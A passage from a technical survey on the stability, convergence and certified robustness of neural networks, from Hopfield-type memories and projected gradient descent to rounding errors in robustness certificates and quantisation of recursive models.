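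The iterated version, z(k+1) = tanh(Wz(k)), has the same fixed points but doesn't always settle. If both units update at once from z = (0.1, −0.1), each takes on roughly twice the other's value, so their signs swap. The state eventually alternates between about (0.96, −0.96) and (−0.96, 0.96). This happens whenever the two units start with opposite signs, which covers half of all starting points.

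For symmetric W, simultaneous updates can't produce anything worse than a two-step cycle. Define an energy for two consecutive states,

F(y, z) = −yᵀWz − bᵀ(y + z) + Σᵢ [G(yᵢ) + G(zᵢ)].

Each update keeps the newer state fixed and replaces the older one with the state that minimises F. F therefore falls until the new state equals the one from two steps earlier.

There are two ways to get rid of the cycle. One is to update the units one at a time. If no unit has a connection to itself, each update sets one zᵢ to the value that minimises E, so E never rises. But the result can depend on the order of the updates. Starting from (0.1, −0.1), updating the first unit first leads to the negative memory, and updating the second unit first leads to the positive one.

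The other way is averaging. Let λ be the smallest eigenvalue of W, and let d = tanh(Wz + b) − z. Since G curves upwards at least as strongly as ½s², a step z ← z + αd changes the energy by at most

−½α[α dᵀWd + (2 − α)‖d‖²].

For α ≤ 1, this is negative whenever α < 2/(1 − λ) and d isn't zero. Here λ = −2, so averaging with α below 2/3 always lowers the energy. This limit holds for every starting state in the square, unlike the limit of 0.2 in the earlier example.

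### The brain-state-in-a-box model

James Anderson and colleagues proposed a memory in 1977 that uses clipping instead of tanh. Its update is

x(k+1) = clip(x(k) + αWx(k)),

where clip limits each entry to [−1, 1]. The state therefore stays in a cube, the "box" of the name, and the memories are usually corners of it. For symmetric W, the energy is E(x) = −½xᵀWx.

To prove that the energy falls, let Δ be the change in x in one step. Because clipping returns the nearest point of the cube, αΔᵀWx ≥ ‖Δ‖². The energy therefore changes by at most −‖Δ‖²/α − ½ΔᵀWΔ. This bound is negative for every nonzero Δ if λ, the smallest eigenvalue of W, is greater than −2/α.

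For the two units with mutual weight 2, the condition is α < 1. With α = 0.25, a state that starts at (0.1, −0.05) reaches the corner (1, 1) in ten steps and stays there. With α = 1.5, a state that starts at the corner (1, −1) alternates between that corner and (−1, 1) forever.

### Settling on the wrong memory

The energy proof shows that the state comes to rest, but not which fixed point it reaches or whether anyone meant to store it. Suppose we want a four-unit box to remember three patterns:

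p₁ = (1, 1, 1, 1), p₂ = (1, 1, −1, −1) and p₃ = (1, −1, 1, −1).

A common rule sets W = ¼(p₁p₁ᵀ + p₂p₂ᵀ + p₃p₃ᵀ). A corner s is a fixed point if sᵢ(Ws)ᵢ ≥ 0 for every i, and it attracts nearby states if all these products are positive. The products are all positive for the three patterns and also for their negatives, because reversing every sign changes none of the products. They are also all positive for eight other corners, so the network has 14 attracting corners for three patterns.

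One of the eight is (1, 1, 1, −1), which differs from each of the three patterns in a single entry. If we present p₁ with its last entry wrong, the state starts at this corner and never moves. No memory could identify which of the three patterns we meant from this input, but the network's output doesn't show that the input was ambiguous.

The unwanted corners have higher energy than the stored patterns, −1.5 instead of −2, but the state can still get stuck at them because it can't climb out of a local minimum to reach a lower one. In this case, if we set the diagonal of W to zero, so that no unit reinforces itself, the only corners that remain fixed are the three patterns and their negatives.

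## Proving that training converges

The four-unit box got its weights from a formula, but most networks get theirs from training. The theorems of the last two sections don't cover training, because they describe how the state changes while the weights stay fixed. As *Architecture of the brain’s visual system enhances network stability and performance* describes, training breaks down if the weights reach values at which the state diverges, because a program can compute a gradient only while the state stays finite. This breakdown can't happen in a bounded network, but its weights can still fail to converge. If the output tanh(w) has to fit a target of 1, gradient descent increases w forever, even though the loss converges.

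Changing the weights while a network runs can also destroy its stability. Each of the two matrices in the NAIS-Net example brings every state to zero within two steps, but alternating between them can make the state grow without limit. This can't happen if the state update contracts in the same norm, and at the same rate, for every set of weights reached during training.

### Projected gradient descent

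*Projected gradient descent* takes an ordinary gradient step and then moves the weights to the nearest point of a permitted set Θ:

θ(j+1) = P[θ(j) − η ∇J(θ(j))],

where P is the orthogonal projection onto Θ. If Θ limits every weight to [−2, 2], P clips each weight to that interval.

The convergence theorem assumes that Θ is closed, bounded and convex, and that the loss J is *L-smooth*, which means that its gradient has Lipschitz constant L. The step size η must be at most 1/L. Progress is measured by the *gradient mapping*, the distance and direction that the weights move, divided by the step size:

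G(θ) = (θ − P[θ − η∇J(θ)])/η.

When a step stays inside Θ, G is the ordinary gradient. On the boundary, for small steps, it is the gradient without the part that would push the weights out of Θ, as *Efficient Regret Minimization in Non-Convex Games* (2017) explains. G is zero exactly at the *stationary points*, where no small move within Θ lowers the loss to first order.

**Descent inequality.** Under these assumptions,

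J(θ(j+1)) ≤ J(θ(j)) − (η/2) ‖G(θ(j))‖².

*Proof.* Let Δ be the change in the weights, so ‖Δ‖ = η‖G‖. Since P returns the nearest point of a convex set, ∇J(θ)ᵀΔ ≤ −‖Δ‖²/η. Smoothness gives J(θ + Δ) ≤ J(θ) + ∇J(θ)ᵀΔ + (L/2)‖Δ‖². Because L ≤ 1/η, the last two terms sum to at most −‖Δ‖²/(2η), which equals −(η/2)‖G‖².

The loss can't fall below its minimum J* on Θ. Adding up the inequality over N steps therefore gives

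smallest ‖G‖² so far ≤ 2(J(θ(0)) − J*)/(ηN).

With η = 1/L, some step reaches ‖G‖ ≤ ε within about 2L(J(θ(0)) − J*)/ε² steps. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (2020) proves this bound and calls it folklore. The bound applies to the smallest ‖G‖ so far, not necessarily the latest, which *Denoising as Projection* (2026) describes as standard for nonconvex losses. G still tends to zero, so the weights approach the set of stationary points. We need a further property of the loss to show that they converge to a single point.

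The limit on the step size matters even when the weights are bounded. The loss J(w) = ½w² has L = 1 and its minimum at 0. On [−1, 1] with η = 3, each update maps w to −2w and then clips the result. This is the example from the section on bounds, in which training alternates between −1 and 1 forever.

Because Θ must be convex, the theorem doesn't cover projection onto the weights that meet De Carli and colleagues' full incremental condition.

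### A target that the network can't reach

Suppose a network has one weight w in [−2, 2] and the output tanh(w), and the target is 1.5. The loss is (1.5 − tanh(w))². Its second derivative never exceeds 3 in size, so any η up to 1/3 is allowed. With η = 0.3 and w = 0 at the start, projected gradient descent gives:

| Step | w | Output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.250 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.716 | 0.614 |
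| 5 | 1.460 | 0.898 | 0.363 |
| 10 | 1.734 | 0.940 | 0.314 |
| 19 | 2.000 | 0.964 | 0.287 |

The weight w stops changing after step 19. The ordinary gradient there is about −0.076, but it only pushes w against its limit, so G is zero. Someone monitoring the ordinary gradient would conclude that training hasn't finished.

Training has reached the best permitted weight, but the output is still off by 0.536. Of this error, 0.5 arises because tanh never exceeds 1, and the other 0.036 comes from the limit on w. Without that limit, w would keep growing, roughly as half the logarithm of the number of steps, and the squared error would approach 0.25.

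### Stationary points that are worse than necessary

In that example the stationary point was also the global minimum on Θ, but in general it need not be. For example, if the output is v tanh(w) and the target is 0.5, the gradient is zero in both weights at v = w = 0. Training that starts there stays there, even though v = 1 and w = 0.55 fit the target almost exactly. Starting from random weights makes this particular failure unlikely.

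Random initialization doesn't ensure that a ReLU network trains to a global minimum. A ReLU unit that outputs zero for every input in the data's range has a zero gradient, so it stays inactive. *Non-convergence to global minimizers for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization* (2024) uses this to prove, under its assumptions, that training a network with one hidden layer misses the global minimum with high probability. Tanh units don't switch off completely, but saturation can make their gradients tiny.

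Other theorems do guarantee a global minimum, but they can require a very wide layer. *A Recipe for Global Convergence Guarantee in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) covers fully connected networks in which one hidden layer has at least as many units as there are training examples, while the others can be narrow. Its proof uses an unbounded activation and weights as large as necessary, so it doesn't carry over directly to a tanh network with bounded weights.

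Most training also estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples. Suppose the estimates are correct on average and their variance is at most σ². *An Elementary Approach to Convergence Guarantees of Optimization Algorithms for Deep Networks* (2020) then proves that projected gradient descent with a fixed step size of 1/(2L) converges, in expectation, to within ε + σ of stationarity. More steps reduce ε, but reducing σ requires larger batches. Adam rescales the step for each weight separately, so neither theorem covers it.

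### Changing the weights while a controller runs

In *adaptive control*, the weights change while the network helps control a machine. The network estimates an unknown part of the machine's dynamics, and the controller subtracts the estimate. The proofs use a *Lyapunov function*, a measure of total error that plays the same role as the energy of a memory network.

Consider a plant dx/dt = θ* tanh(x) + u, where θ* is unknown and the controller has to bring x to 0. It applies u = −kx − θ̂ tanh(x), where θ̂ is its current estimate of θ*, and updates the estimate by

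dθ̂/dt = γ x tanh(x).

To prove that x goes to zero, let V = ½x² + (θ* − θ̂)²/(2γ). When we differentiate V and substitute the update rule, the terms containing the unknown weight error cancel, leaving dV/dt = −kx². So V never increases, and x must tend to 0.

The estimate may not converge to θ*. With k = 2, γ = 1, θ* = 1, x(0) = 0.1 and θ̂(0) = 0, the state decays roughly like 0.1e^(−t), and θ̂ ends near 0.005. The feedback is strong enough to drive the state to zero without an accurate estimate. Identifying the weights normally requires inputs that keep varying enough to distinguish different weights, a condition called *persistent excitation*.

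Real networks also have an approximation error, say at most ε̄, and it can make the weights drift. One remedy is a leak, which changes the update to dθ̂/dt = γ(x tanh(x) − sθ̂). The same calculation then gives

V(t) ≤ e^(−ct) V(0) + d/c, with c = min(k, γs) and d = ε̄²/(2k) + sθ*²/2.

Guarantees in this field typically bound the error by a fading term plus a constant. For s = 0.1 and ε̄ = 0.1, with the other values as before, d/c = 0.525, so the weight error eventually stays below about 1.03. An untrained estimate of 0 has an error of 1, so the bound doesn't show that the network has learned anything.

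*System Identification and Control Using Lyapunov-Based Deep Neural Networks without Persistent Excitation* (2025) proves a bound of this form for deep networks. The bound covers the tracking and weight errors together, and how tightly it limits the weight error depends on the size of the constant. Patil, Le and colleagues (2024) prove a stronger result for tracking in *Lyapunov-Based Deep Residual Neural Network (ResNet) Adaptive Control*. They show that the tracking error of a controller based on a residual network tends to zero. Good tracking still doesn't imply correct weights, as the plant above shows.

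### Computing the constants

The cancellation in the example is exact because the output is linear in the weight. In a deep network Φ with input x, it leaves a remainder R:

Φ(x, θ*) − Φ(x, θ̂) = (∂Φ/∂θ)(θ* − θ̂) + R.

Proofs often assume that a bound on R is known. In *Bounds on Deep Neural Network Partial Derivatives with Respect to Parameters*, Patil, Fallin and colleagues (2025) show how to compute one when the weights stay in a compact convex set. They prove that ‖R‖ is at most ‖θ* − θ̂‖² times a quadratic polynomial in the size of the input, whose coefficients are determined by the layer sizes, the weight limit and the activation.

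Their formulas are simplest for bounded activations. Suppose that each of the k + 1 weight matrices has norm at most θ̄, that the activation's slope is at most 1, and that each layer's activation vector has length at most a₀. Then

‖∂Φ/∂θ‖ ≤ θ̄ᵏ ‖xₐ‖ + a₀(1 + θ̄ + … + θ̄ᵏ⁻¹),

where xₐ is the input with a 1 appended for the biases. Take one input in [−1, 1], nine tanh units per layer plus a constant entry, and θ̄ = 2. The bound is about 33 for three hidden layers and about 4,700 for ten.

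These figures also show how slow training with a convergence guarantee can be. For half the squared error, a bound on L computed this way includes the square of the bound on ∂Φ/∂θ. That restricts the certified step size to less than 0.0009 for three layers and less than 0.00000005 for ten. With three layers, an initial loss of 1 above the minimum and ε = 0.01, the theorem's guarantee requires more than 20 million steps. Training may well converge with much larger steps, but this calculation doesn't prove it.

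The printed bound on the second derivatives can be too small. For a network V₁ tanh(V₀x) with V₁ = 0, it gives 0 for the mixed derivative, but the true value is x(1 − tanh²(V₀x)). This happens because the bound includes a factor ‖V₁‖ that differentiating with respect to V₁ removes. For tanh networks, using a common limit θ̄ of at least 1 avoids the problem.

### Chi's sure convergence

*Constructive Universal Approximation and Sure Convergence for Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (Chi, 2025) describes o1Neuro, a network trained by random search instead of gradients. Each unit outputs 1 if a weighted sum of at most two inputs exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise. The slope of such a unit is zero almost everywhere, so gradients can't guide training.

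In each round, the algorithm goes through the units of the last hidden layer in order. For each unit, it draws K random settings of the weights and threshold, compares them with the current setting and with settings taken from other units, and finds the one that most reduces the squared error left by the earlier units. It replaces the current setting only if the score improves by more than a factor of 1 + ε₀. It then updates the lower units that feed into this one. At the end of the round, it gives new random weights to every idle unit (one that no output currently uses).

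The theorem holds for any K ≥ 1 and ε₀ ≥ 0, provided there are enough idle units. If the last of L hidden layers has M units, each earlier layer l must have at least 2^(L−l)(M + 1). With L = 3 and M = 100, the first two layers need 404 and 202 units. With probability tending to 1 as the number of rounds grows, the search finishes with every last-layer unit achieving at least 1/(1 + ε₀) of the largest error reduction possible at its turn.

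The proof works because a finite data set allows only finitely many patterns of zeros and ones. Each round has some positive probability of randomly creating the best pattern among the idle units, so the probability of missing it forever is zero. The result is a greedy optimum, since each unit is the best addition to the units before it. Choosing all the units together could still fit the data better.

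The theorem gives no general limit on the number of rounds. Chi derives one for a noiseless linear target with p binary inputs and R₀ terms whose coefficients shrink very quickly. Given enough data and wide enough layers, training succeeds within 4ᴸκR₀p rounds with probability at least 1 − R₀e^(−κK). For L = 2, R₀ = 10, p = 20 and K = 15, guaranteeing at least a 99% chance of success takes about 1,470 rounds.

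Chi's experiments used five rounds. With 20,000 training examples, these took 715 seconds on a desktop computer, after about nine minutes of tuning. At that speed, 1,470 rounds would take nearly two and a half days. Chi acknowledges that in practice the optimisation rarely runs to completion, and finishing it might not help. In his simulations, accuracy on new data peaked after the first or second round and then declined slightly because the network began to overfit. The good predictions he reports therefore support the method, but they don't show that its convergence theorem is useful.

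### Networks that exist but that no algorithm can compute

Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022) show in *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks* that sometimes a good network provably exists but no training method can find it. They study how to recover an unknown x from measurements y = Ax + e, where e is noise and there are fewer measurements than unknowns, as in magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). A common approach is to look for an x that fits the measurements and whose entries have a small sum of absolute values.

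For these optimisation problems, networks that output exact solutions for any finite set of samples exist. But for every whole number K above 2, Colbrook and colleagues construct a class of well-conditioned problems with the following properties:

- No algorithm can compute a network accurate to K digits for every problem in the class, and no randomised algorithm can do so with a probability above ½.
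- An algorithm can reach K − 1 digits, but no fixed amount of training data is always enough.
- An algorithm can reach K − 2 digits with a fixed amount of data, which can be as little as one sample.

The key assumption is that algorithms receive A, y and the example solutions as rounded numbers. They can ask for as many digits as they like but must stop after finitely many. For example, suppose the problem is to minimise |x₁| + |x₂| subject to x₁ + ax₂ = 1. If a is slightly below 1, the solution is (1, 0), and if a is slightly above 1, it is close to (0, 1). When a is exactly 1, every point between them is a solution. An algorithm that reads finitely many digits of a = 1 must return the same answer for values slightly above and below 1 that round to those digits, and that answer is wrong by about 0.7 or more for at least one of them.

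Colbrook and colleagues also trained networks on problems from three such classes, with 20 unknowns, 19 measurements and 8,000 samples. For K = 1, 3 and 6, one standard architecture had errors of about 0.3, 0.003 and 0.000003. Making the data a million times more precise didn't reduce these errors.

This rules out a training method that works for every problem of this kind, but the classes are specially built and change with K. The theorem doesn't show that a particular data set is hard, and K − 2 digits may be enough for an application. It also doesn't address whether gradient descent converges, which can happen even if the resulting network lacks the last digit.

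### FIRENETs

In this literature, "stable" means that a small change in the input causes only a small change in the output. In image recovery, stability depends on the measurements. If a network accurately recovers two very different images from nearly identical measurements, a tiny disturbance can turn one set of measurements into the other, and the network then returns the wrong image.

The *fast iterative restarted networks* (FIRENETs) of Colbrook and colleagues come with a proof for cases where this can't happen. The images must be close to *sparse in levels*, which means that they have few non-zero coefficients at each scale of detail. The matrix A must satisfy a condition called the *weighted robust null space property in levels*. One consequence is that any two such sparse vectors satisfy

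‖x − x′‖ ≤ C ‖A(x − x′)‖,

so images that differ a lot also have clearly different measurements.

Under these conditions, an algorithm constructs a network φₙ, with a number of hidden layers proportional to n, such that

‖φₙ(y) − x‖ ≤ constant × (δ + e^(−n)).

Here δ bounds the sum of the measurement error and the image's distance from exact sparsity. Adding 1 to n divides the second term by about 2.7, so n = 14 brings it below one millionth, but the error from δ remains at any depth.

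The network's output converges as layers are added. The algorithm derives the weights from the measurement matrix A and the steps of an optimisation method instead of training them by gradient descent, so the proof avoids the problem of bad stationary points. For MRI-like measurements, a suitable random sampling pattern gives A the required property with high probability.

Colbrook and colleagues searched for small disturbances that would damage a network's output, and easily found some that completely deformed the images from AUTOMAP, a trained network for MRI. For a FIRENET, even a much more carefully tuned search produced errors no larger than about the size of the disturbance. The theorem is better evidence than this test, because it covers disturbances that the search missed.

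### Accurate networks with unstable answers

Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021) prove in *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* that fixing a classifier's architecture can make stability impossible. They construct tasks on which some ReLU network of a given size labels all the training and validation data correctly, but every network of that size gives a wrong answer arbitrarily close to some of those points. On these tasks, a network whose size depends on the data can be both accurate and stable.

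The theorem applies only when there is enough data for the architecture, which for two hidden layers of 100 units means about a million examples times an unspecified constant. The distance over which the stable network is guaranteed to be correct shrinks with the fourth power of the number of examples, so ten times as much data makes it 10,000 times smaller. In practice, differences within that distance may be smaller than the measurement noise.

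Stability doesn't always require a different architecture. *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning* (Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues, 2023) shows that a stable and an unstable network can have the same architecture, zero loss and almost identical weights. For example, suppose a classifier outputs 1 when β(x − t) ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise, with β > 0, and the data are x = 0 with label 0 and x = 1 with label 1. Both t = 1 and t = 0.5 give zero loss. With t = 1, any decrease from x = 1 changes the output, while with t = 0.5 either input can change by almost 0.5 without changing it. The biases, −βt, differ by 0.5β, which we can make as small as we like. Small weights and a small Lipschitz constant before the threshold therefore don't ensure stability.

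The theorem assumes a first hidden layer at least twice as wide as the input, ReLU-like activations, a hard threshold at the output and a loss computed after the threshold. It doesn't cover classical sigmoidal activations such as tanh. Its data distributions place many points exactly on the unstable network's decision boundary. With 10,000 examples, at least 4,500 are almost certain to be unstable. Ordinary training usually computes the loss before the threshold, which provides more information. In the one-input example, gradient descent on the log loss moves t towards 0.5.

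Testing can miss the instability too. Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues construct distributions for which a network is stable at almost every point, but each new sample has a probability of k/2ⁿ⁺¹ of being unstable, where n is the number of inputs and k depends on the construction. For n = 20 and k = 1, this is about one in two million, so a test of 10,000 samples has a 99.5% chance of finding no instability. The number of samples needed to find such failures grows exponentially with n.

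## Checking a trained network against its theorem

A theorem applies only to a network that meets its assumptions and runs the way the proof describes, and a saved file of weights may do neither. Checking one takes five steps:

1. Write out what the theorem quantifies over: which weights, inputs and starting states, in which norm and at what rate.
2. Recompute the theorem's condition from the saved weights.
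3. Try to refute the conclusion. Run two starting states under one input, iterate far past the training length, and search for the steepest local slope.
4. Check the arithmetic of the deployed program: rounding, quantisation and solver tolerance.
5. Check the system around the network.

### The countercurrent multiplier network

*Countercurrent Multiplier Networks* (Khilar, 2026) borrows a design from the kidney, where a hairpin-shaped tube carries fluid down and back up. Weak pumps between the two limbs build up a large difference in concentration along the tube. The paper is a single-author preprint from July, and all its networks have fewer than 100,000 weights.

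The network processes a sequence of N positions. It keeps two streams of values, D (descending) and A (ascending), which both start as a copy of the encoded input c. Each iteration has three stages:

1. *Pump.* Compute g = κ tanh(W[D; A] + b) and m = ½(D + A). Set D to m + ½g and A to m − ½g.
2. *Leak.* Replace D by (1 − λ)D + λc, and A by (1 − λ)A + λc.
3. *Flow.* Shift D one position forwards and A one position backwards. The first entry of D becomes c₀ again, and the last entry of D moves into the last place of A. This is the hairpin.

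After a set number of iterations, an ordinary layer computes the answer from D.

The pump's effect never exceeds κ, but the hairpin lets small effects add up. Khilar proves that with a constant pump g and no leak, D rises by g per position at the fixed point, so the difference in D between the two ends is g(N − 1). If both streams flow the same way, the difference is zero. The leak speeds up settling but reduces the difference. For N = 32, the difference is 31g after 9,417 iterations without a leak, 2.84g after 213 iterations at λ = 0.05, and g after 52 iterations at λ = 0.2. Stacking up to 128 layers recovered only 60% of the leak-free difference at λ = 0.05 and 42% at λ = 0.2.

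### Two theorems with different conclusions

Khilar's Theorem 1 concerns the size of the largest entry in either stream. The pump adds at most κ/2 to it, the leak pulls it towards c, and the flow only moves entries around. With C for the largest entry of c and λ for the smallest leak, the size therefore approaches a limit no larger than

M* = C + (1 − λ)κ/(2λ).

Theorems 1 and 2 share little. Theorem 2 concerns a modified network that divides W by its Euclidean norm and caps the pump at γ < 1. The modified network also mixes the state before the pump and leak with the state after them, which gets weight β.

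| | Theorem 1 | Theorem 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Every W and b, if all leaks are above 0 | Rescaled W, and only if (1 − λ)(1 + γ) < 1 |
| Inputs | Any; M* grows with C | Any input that stays constant during the run |
| Starting states | All | All |
| Norm | Largest entry | Euclidean |
| Rate per iteration | 1 − λ, towards a ball | (1 − β) + β(1 − λ)(1 + γ), towards a point |
| Conclusion | The state ends up no larger than M* | One fixed point, which every start reaches |

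"Converges to a ball" means only that the state ends up inside the ball, where it can keep changing. For example, with two positions, one value per stream, c = 0.1 at both positions, λ = 0.1, κ = 1 and the pump g = tanh(−10A), the second entry of D ends up alternating between about 0.32 and −0.12 from the usual start. Theorem 1 still holds, since M* is 4.6 and no entry comes near it.

The table also shows which accuracy score belongs to the network with the contraction proof. On a synthetic task about nearby brackets, that network reached an R² of 0.697, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. The unrestricted network reached 0.908, but Theorem 2 does not apply to it.

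### Recomputing the condition

The calculation has to use the weights the network will run with. If the program derives its weights from stored free parameters, those are the derived weights, and if it will run with 8-bit weights, they are the 8-bit values. Rounding a row of 64 weights to multiples of 0.004 can raise its row sum by up to 0.128, which is enough to violate a condition such as ρ < 1 when ρ was 0.95 before rounding.

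The check also has to use the worst value of each quantity instead of the average. In one of Khilar's experiments, the leaks after training ranged from 0.031 to 0.044, with a mean of 0.036. For κ = 1, the mean would give a limit of C + 13.4, but the theorem uses the smallest leak, which gives C + 15.6.

Row-sum norms are easy to compute, but the Euclidean norm of a matrix requires an iterative method. The usual one, *power iteration*, repeatedly multiplies a vector by MᵀM and measures how much M stretches the result, giving estimates that approach the norm from below. Suppose M stretches one direction by 1.01 and another by 0.99, and the starting vector lies mostly along the second. After ten rounds the estimate is 0.990, so M appears to satisfy a limit of 1 even though its norm is 1.01.

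A proof needs an upper bound. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, uses *Gram iteration*, which starts from A₀ = M and repeats

Aₖ₊₁ = AₖᵀAₖ.

Each round squares the norm, so after k rounds the norm of Aₖ is ‖M‖^(2ᵏ). The square root of the sum of Aₖ's squared entries, ‖Aₖ‖_F, is at least this norm and at most √r times it, where r is the matrix's rank. Taking the 2ᵏ-th root of ‖Aₖ‖_F therefore gives an upper bound on ‖M‖ that is too large by a factor of at most r^(1/2ᵏ⁺¹). For r = 512, this factor is 22.6 at the start and 1.0008 after 12 rounds. Murray also bounds the rounding errors in the calculation, so the computed bound is never below ‖M‖.

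Theorem 2's condition, like the CFN's, is stricter than necessary. The theorem bounds the stretch of the pump stage by 1 + γ. However, m enters both streams with the same sign and ½g enters them with opposite signs, so their contributions to the distance are orthogonal and their squares add. This limits the stretch to at most √(1 + γ²/2). With a smallest leak of 0.05, Khilar's version requires γ < 0.053, while the sharper one requires only γ < 0.46.

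### Trying to refute the conclusion

The simplest test is to run two copies of the network from different starting states on the same inputs and record the distance between their states, in the theorem's norm. If the theorem gives a rate ρ, the distance after k steps can't exceed ρᵏ times the original distance, apart from rounding. For incremental ISS, the limit is the β term of its definition. A single pair that exceeds the limit shows an error in the proof, the code or the check.

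Pairs that merge are much weaker evidence, because both copies may have started in the region that leads to the same fixed point. If 1% of starting states lead to a second fixed point, a random pair has about a 2% chance of revealing it, and there is about a 14% chance that none of 100 pairs will. Including extreme starts, such as opposite corners of the permitted region, helps. Testing a network like Khilar's also requires changing the program, because it always starts both streams at c.

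Long runs reveal slow growth. A state that grows by 1% per step is only 27% larger after 24 steps, but nearly seven times larger after 192. Khilar's training runs lasted 24 steps and the longest test lasted 192. The tasks were to predict the distance from each bracket in Python code to its partner, the nesting depth at each character, and missing characters in English text. The first two tasks are scored by R² and the third by accuracy.

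| Network | Bracket distance, 24 → 192 steps | Nesting depth | Missing characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countercurrent | 0.765 → 0.673 | 0.164 → 0.199 | 0.557 → 0.464 |
| Neural cellular automaton | 0.755 → −129.4 | 0.258 → −439.6 | 0.612 → 0.042 |
| Antisymmetric network | 0.639 → −38.0 | 0.186 → −347.0 | 0.629 → 0.021 |

The other two networks add a correction to the state at every step and have no proven limit on the state's size. On the bracket task, the cellular automaton's state grew from 2.35 to 37.5 on average, while the countercurrent network's went from 0.50 to 0.49. A version of the countercurrent network without the hairpin was just as stable, so the bound comes from the leak, as in the proof of Theorem 1.

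The countercurrent network nonetheless lost 12% of its score on bracket distance and 17% on missing characters. Its state had evidently not settled after 24 steps, and its accuracy depends on stopping at the right time. On the synthetic bracket task, the state did seem to settle, as the change per step fell from 0.027 after 32 steps to 0.00046 after 512. Theorem 1 does not imply this, so it is an observation about those trained weights.

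The *local slope* is the largest factor by which the update stretches a very small difference at a given state and input. A search for the steepest slope starts from states that the network actually visits. Power iteration finds the direction that stretches most, and gradient ascent then changes the state and input to increase the stretch. The largest slope found is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, while the theorem gives an upper bound. If the lower bound exceeds the upper bound, there is an error somewhere. If the search finds only slopes below 1 and the theorem's bound is above 1, the network may still be a contraction, but the search doesn't prove it.

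For the contracting version of the network, Khilar used power iteration to measure a constant of 0.882 before training and 0.982 afterwards. The proof of contraction comes from the formula in the table, evaluated with the trained leaks and the chosen γ and β, not from these measurements. They do show that training shrank the margin below 1. A difference in the slowest direction halves in about 5.5 iterations at 0.882 and about 38 at 0.982.

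Khilar attributes the low R² of 0.697 to this slow convergence, but the scores only partly support that. R² was 0.081, 0.296, 0.559 and 0.694 with 2, 8, 32 and 256 solver iterations, so it had nearly stopped improving by 256. The remaining gap to 0.908 more likely comes from the weak pump that the contraction condition requires, or from the difficulty of training under that condition.

### Rounding

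Nearly every theorem so far assumes exact real numbers. A program rounds after each operation, with a relative error of at most u, about 0.00000006 in single precision and 0.0005 in half precision. Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic and probabilistic rounding error analysis of neural networks in floating-point arithmetic*, start from a standard result that n operations in a row cause a relative error of at most

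γₙ = nu/(1 − nu), if nu < 1.

For n = 1,000, the bound is 0.00006 in single precision and 0.95 in half precision, which is so large that it is almost uninformative. If each rounding error has mean zero whatever the earlier errors were, √n roughly replaces n in the bound. A half-precision bound of about 0.06 then holds with a probability of at least 99.9%.

Suppose the exact update of an iterated network contracts with rate L, and rounding adds an error of at most ε at each step. The distance e between the computed and exact states then satisfies e(k+1) ≤ L e(k) + ε. If the two states start equal, e never exceeds ε/(1 − L), which is 8.5ε at L = 0.882 and 56ε at L = 0.982. The bound on rounding error therefore grows as training pushes the network toward the edge of stability at L = 1.

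Rounding can also remove the unique fixed point. For example, the update x ← 0.9x converges to 0 from every start in exact arithmetic. If each result is rounded to the nearest whole number, 4 becomes 3.6 and then 4 again, so all nine whole numbers from −4 to 4 are fixed points. With x ← −0.9x and the same rounding, the state can alternate between 4 and −4. In both cases the state stays within ε/(1 − L) = 0.5/0.1 = 5 of the exact fixed point, and this bound is the part of the guarantee that still holds with rounding.

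Any deterministic program with a finite number of states eventually repeats a state, then cycles or stays in one state. *Integer-State Dynamics of Quantized Spiking Neural Networks for Efficient Hardware Acceleration* (2026) points this out for networks with integer states and warns that the cycles need not be short or useful. So the claim that a network "always reaches a fixed point or a cycle" on a given chip is true of every such program under a constant input.

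### When a correct certificate fails in the running program

Classifiers often come with a *robustness certificate*, a proof that changing an input by less than some radius r won't change its class. The Lipschitz version is a short calculation. If the winning class's score exceeds every other class's score by more than L·r, where L is the Lipschitz constant of that difference, the class can't change within r.

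Murray looked for false certificates on three image classifiers that ran in single precision. The certifier used exact arithmetic and had a machine-checked proof. Murray found false certificates only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, and found none among the test images at the radii people normally use.

Murray then added a bias of one million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and subtracted its effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and L stays the same. In single precision the rounding errors grew about a millionfold, because the program had to subtract huge numbers to recover a small result. Test accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. But for 24 of the 9,549 test images with a certificate, the search found another image within the certified radius that the network classified differently. With a similar change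 to the CIFAR-10 network, this happened for 370 images, or 7.9%.

A larger L can't fix this because a network in floating-point arithmetic has no Lipschitz constant. Rounding can make its outputs for two inputs differ by a fixed amount, however close the inputs are. Murray bounds the rounding error separately, layer by layer. If the error entering a layer is at most D, the error leaving it is at most αD + β, where α is close to the norm of the layer's weights and β covers the layer's own rounding. The lead must then exceed L·r plus the error bounds at both inputs.

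On MNIST, the stricter check reduced the share of certified images only from 95.7% to 95.5%. On CIFAR-10, the share fell from 46.1% to 18.9%, or to 33.0% with extra measurements in double precision. The method certifies nothing in half precision. It also requires activations that the computer evaluates without rounding, such as ReLU or clipping. This excludes tanh and the logistic function, and therefore most of the gated networks described here.

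The order of operations matters too. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 and 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, and *TAO* (2025) lists merged operations and task scheduling as further sources of variation. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks whose behaviour depends on such details, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results on them. A bound on rounding therefore has to hold for any order of summation, as Murray's does, unless the deployed program fixes the order.

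### Quantisation

*Quantisation* rounds weights or internal values to far fewer levels, such as 256 for 8 bits and 16 for 4 bits. *Quantizing Recursive Reasoning Models* (Ingolfsson, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) tested it on a network that solves hard Sudoku puzzles by applying one small block repeatedly. Some of its layers run 336 times per puzzle.

| Precision | Puzzles solved completely |
|---|---|
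| Full | 84.1% |
| 8 bits | 84.2% |
| 4 bits, weights only | 78.5% |
| 4 bits, one scale for all values in a layer | 0.0% |
| 4 bits, one scale per small block of values | 80.1% |

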